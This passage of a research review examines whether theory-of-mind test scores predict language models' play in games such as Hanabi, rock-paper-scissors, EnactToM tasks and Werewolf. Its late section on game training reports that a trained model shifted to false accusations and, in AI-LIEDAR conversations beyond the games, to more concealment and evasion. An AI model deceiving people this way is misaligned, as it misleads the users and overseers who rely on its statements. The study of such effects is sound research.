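| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 96.8 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 96.7 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 63.7 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted nearly every move by its opponent but played little better than a random player. Models still lost points when the prompt included the opponent's predicted or actual next move. Mixtral lost 0.64 points per round with predictions that were right 92% of the time, and Llama 3 70B (2024) lost 0.24 points per round with the actual move.

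The high prediction scores may not reflect much understanding. The researchers got them by having the model continue the record of the game, and after 20 rounds of "rock" the most likely next word is "rock". When they posed the prediction as a question instead, Mixtral's accuracy fell to 59.6%, and to 33.5% with step-by-step reasoning, which is no better than guessing. Mixtral may therefore have been continuing a pattern rather than failing to use information it had about its opponent.

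By contrast, the DeepSeek model played almost perfectly but predicted poorly. It also did badly at this game against an opponent that reacted to its moves, losing 0.91 points per round. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other.

### Explaining clues in Hanabi

Liang and colleagues tested 14 models on Hanabi, with five copies of the same model in each team and 30 to 50 games per model. For each clue, the researchers collected three statements: the giver's reason for the clue, the receiver's interpretation, and the giver's prediction of that interpretation. Another language model compared the statements. The first-order score measures how well the receiver's interpretation matches the giver's reason. The second-order score measures how well the giver's prediction matches the receiver's interpretation.

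Suppose Sam says "red" to get Nora to keep her red 3, and he expects her to understand. If she thinks he wants her to play it, both scores are low.

The paper reports game scores on a 100-point scale, which the table converts to Hanabi's usual 25 points.

| Model | Game score | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 7.5 | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 7.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
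| QwQ-32B (2025) | 7.1 | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | 6.4 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 6.3 | 86.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 5.7 | 82.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 5.0 | 85.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 30B (2025) | 4.9 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 1.8 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 1.5 | 77.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (2025) | 1.3 | 66.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 1.3 | 77.4 | 57.0 |
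| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 1.0 | 72.5 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.9 | 62.0 | 20.7 |

Across the 14 models, game scores correlated at 0.76 with first-order scores and 0.58 with second-order scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's clue matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret one, and recommend that developers focus on the first skill.

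The difference between the two correlations is too uncertain to support that advice. With only 14 models, the plausible range for the correlation is about 0.38 to 0.92 for first-order scores and 0.07 to 0.85 for second-order scores. If the true correlations were equal, a gap this large would appear about one time in nine. Six of the models are Llamas, which probably share strengths and weaknesses, so the sample is effectively smaller than 14.

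There are also clear exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B beat Qwen3 30B by 9 points on first-order inference and 15 on second-order inference, yet its teams scored barely a third as much as Qwen3's. All the teams played poorly compared with those in other studies, such as SPIN-Bench, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13.0 points with five players. These correlations therefore only reflect differences among poor players.

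The inference scores depend on the play, because each model interpreted its own team's clues. A team that gives simple, useful clues will find them easy to explain and will also score more points. Testing every model on the same clues would avoid this problem.

### Why a correlation may only reflect general ability

Even a precise correlation across models would not show why the two scores rise together. Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at almost everything, including following rules, remembering discards and explaining a clue. If general ability correlated at 0.87 with both inference and play, then inference and play would correlate at about 0.76 (0.87 × 0.87) even if neither affected the other.

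A partial correlation removes the part that a third measure can account for. If a is the inference score, b the game score and c a measure of general ability, such as a mathematics test, the formula is:

r(a, b given c) = (r_ab − r_ac × r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²) × (1 − r_bc²))

If the mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.8 with both inference and play, the partial correlation between inference and play would be (0.76 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.33, compared with the original 0.76. Inference would still help predict play, but much less. A mathematics test measures general ability only roughly, so some of that 0.33 could still come from general ability.

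Liang and colleagues did not include such a control, but their table allows a narrower calculation. First-order and second-order scores correlate at 0.84. First-order scores correlate with play at 0.63 when second-order scores are held constant, while second-order scores correlate with play at −0.19 when first-order scores are held constant. This fits their view that interpreting clues matters more, though 14 models are very few for this calculation and neither score measures general ability.

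An intervention gives stronger evidence than a correlation between scores and play. If researchers change only how a model reasons about its partner and its play improves, general ability cannot explain the improvement.

### An early test with both kinds of evidence

In *LLM-Coordination* (2023, final version 2025), Agashe, Fan and colleagues combined a correlation with an intervention. They wrote three questions about each of 66 situations from four cooperative games, covering the state of the game, what the partner intended or needed to know, and the best next move. GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the game's state, but no model reached 40% on choosing the next move.

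Four models also played the games: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) and Mixtral 8x7B. In Hanabi, game scores correlated strongly with accuracy on questions about both the partner and the state of the game. In Overcooked, a cooking game where everyone can see everything, scores correlated strongly with accuracy on questions about the state of the game but only moderately with accuracy on questions about the partner. This pattern would be expected if the questions measured what they were meant to. But with only four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

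The intervention added a step before each Hanabi move in which GPT-4 Turbo explained its partner's last action and suggested a helpful clue. In another step, the model checked its chosen move for serious mistakes.

| GPT-4 Turbo in two-player Hanabi | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 4.3 |
| Checking step only | 10.3 |
| Both steps | 13.3 |

Thinking about the partner added 3 points, and checking for mistakes added 6. The 3 points may not come entirely from a better understanding of the partner, since thinking about the partner also produced advice about the next clue. Each average appears to come from only three games. In a game about escaping a pursuer, the same kind of step raised the success rate from 50% to 83%, which probably means five escapes in six attempts instead of three.

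### Reporting and acting on the same tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities on the same tasks, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain a gap between them. Two or more agents work in a simulated house. Each can enter only some of the rooms, has some private facts and can send only a few messages. In a simple task, one agent puts a bowl on a table and another, which may not have seen this, has to confirm that the bowl is there. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows. They discarded any task that agents could not complete even when everyone had all the private facts.

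The abstract contrasts a score of 0% for acting on the hard tasks with 45% for answering the belief questions, but the two scores are calculated differently. For the 0%, a task counts only if a model completed it in all three attempts, while the 45% is an average over single attempts. The table uses single attempts for both.

| Model | Standard: acts (%) | Standard: reports (%) | Hard: acts (%) | Hard: reports (%) |
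|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 (2025) | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026)* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026)* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025)* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

*Some attempts are missing and count as failures.

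On the hard tasks, the gap between answering belief questions correctly and acting correctly is still large, at 45% to 5%. On the standard tasks it disappears, and both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. The way the researchers made the hard tasks probably explains much of this difference. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard tasks, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. This method favored tasks that are hard to complete, but not tasks with hard belief questions.

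The table also shows how easily a shared cause can produce a correlation. Scores for acting and reporting have a correlation of 0.63 on the standard tasks, but a missing attempt lowers both scores. Without the three models that have missing attempts, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

Records of failed attempts give better evidence of what goes wrong. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had guessed wrong. Nora and Sam would fail in the same way if Sam mentioned the exchange rule on Sunday. In eight of the failures, an agent did its physical task but never told the teammate who needed to know.

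### Does practice on belief questions improve interaction?

If belief tracking were the missing skill, methods that raise scores on belief questions should also improve conversations and games. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried two prompting methods and two training methods, one of them ExploreToM's, on Llama 3.1 8B (2024). They also tried three of the four on GPT-4o (2024). All four methods improved the models' results on existing theory-of-mind tests.

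None of the methods significantly improved the models' overall results in helping simulated users with school subjects, documents or code. On school subjects, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.25. Emotional support improved slightly, with GPT-4o's best average rising from 7.37 to 7.58 on a set of counseling conversations. Both training methods lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40 points. When 100 people compared replies without knowing which version had written them, they showed no consistent preference.

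Helping someone with physics may not depend much on tracking false beliefs, so these results are weak evidence about Hanabi or Werewolf. ExploreToM-8B's results in Decrypto are more relevant, and the training had no visible benefit there either.

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a theory-of-mind component helped Llama 3.1 8B in a cooperative task, but adding a component for the model's own beliefs then lowered its performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both components.

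How well a score predicts play may also depend on the kind of question the test uses. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training small models to infer what the other side wants, act, and then anticipate the reply. Skill at predicting the other side's next action was the best predictor of negotiation results, ahead of skill at inferring preferences. Most belief-tracking tests don't measure whether a model can predict how someone will respond to the model's own move.

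### Training on the games themselves

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B (2025) on games instead of questions. They used Werewolf and two games about secret words, Undercover and Insider. They held back three others for testing: Spyfall, in which a spy must hide that he doesn't know the location everyone else knows; Resistance, in which spies sabotage missions; and Chameleon, in which one player must bluff about a secret word.

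The model first learned to imitate three stronger models' play in 292 games they won. It then played many more games, with winning as its main reward. The table shows how often it won against Gemma 3 27B (2025). Each cell covers 360 games.

| Qwen3-4B | Trained games (%) | Held-out games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| With a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| After imitating winners | 56.7 | 39.7 |
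| After 180 steps of playing for wins | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| After 240 steps | 85.6 | 44.7 |

The strategy guide, the best prompting method He and colleagues tried, added about 6 points across the six games. Imitation helped only with games the model had practiced, whereas playing for wins also helped with new ones. The 54.4% win rate on new games is a best case, because they chose the stopping point that did best on those games. A second run with the same method won only 38.1% of them after 180 steps. Ten runs with fewer games per step averaged 45.8% at the end, so 7 points is a more realistic estimate of the gain on new games than 16.

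The transcripts show that the majority side learned to coordinate. In Werewolf, the Seer revealed what she had learned in 35% of her speeches after imitation and in 63% after 180 steps. The villagers all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and won 36 of those 37.

Some of this coordination was copying. In one game, the Seer said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted" and that she would vote for them. The other villagers repeated this nearly word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. Repeating the Seer's speech helps villagers agree on a vote but requires little thought about what anyone believes. It may depend on having teammates that are copies of the same model, since the trained model filled every seat on its team in these tests. He and colleagues did not test the model alongside people.

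The model also got worse at Chameleon, a task that requires perspective taking. Players who know the secret word should give clues that the chameleon can't use. After 180 steps, 20% of the model's clues in that role were the secret word itself, up from 5% after imitation.

The form of deception changed. Players on the hidden side more often accused someone they knew to be innocent (34% of speeches, up from 22%) and less often stated a fact they knew to be false (8%, down from 13%). An accusation is safer because the other players can't check it against the record. A similar change appeared outside the games. In Su and colleagues' AI-LIEDAR conversations, plain falsehoods fell from 47% after imitation to 31% after 240 steps, while concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. The share of fully truthful conversations did not change significantly.

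The improvement in deception did not carry over to a new opponent. On the hidden side, the model's win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% to 74.4%, but it stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not trained against. On the majority side, the model improved by about 16 points against both opponents. It had apparently learned to predict Gemma's beliefs without learning how to work out a new listener's.

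He and colleagues did not test the model on belief questions before and after training, so their study cannot show whether learning to play also improves belief tracking. They cite a 2026 study by Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam that trained small models on belief questions. The models improved on questions like those in training but not when the structure of the task changed.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) comes closer to measuring both abilities in one training run. The model's training targets included identifying hidden roles and influencing votes, and it improved at both as its game results improved. Playing on the good side, the trained model won 72% to 96% of its games, depending on the opponent. It identified roles about equally well against Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.7-Max, but in the games against Qwen3-4B, other players followed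 its lead more often (73% versus 63%) and the village voted out more of the wolves (91% versus 85%). Two opponents are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with the Werewolf game that the village lost even though its Seer had identified a wolf.
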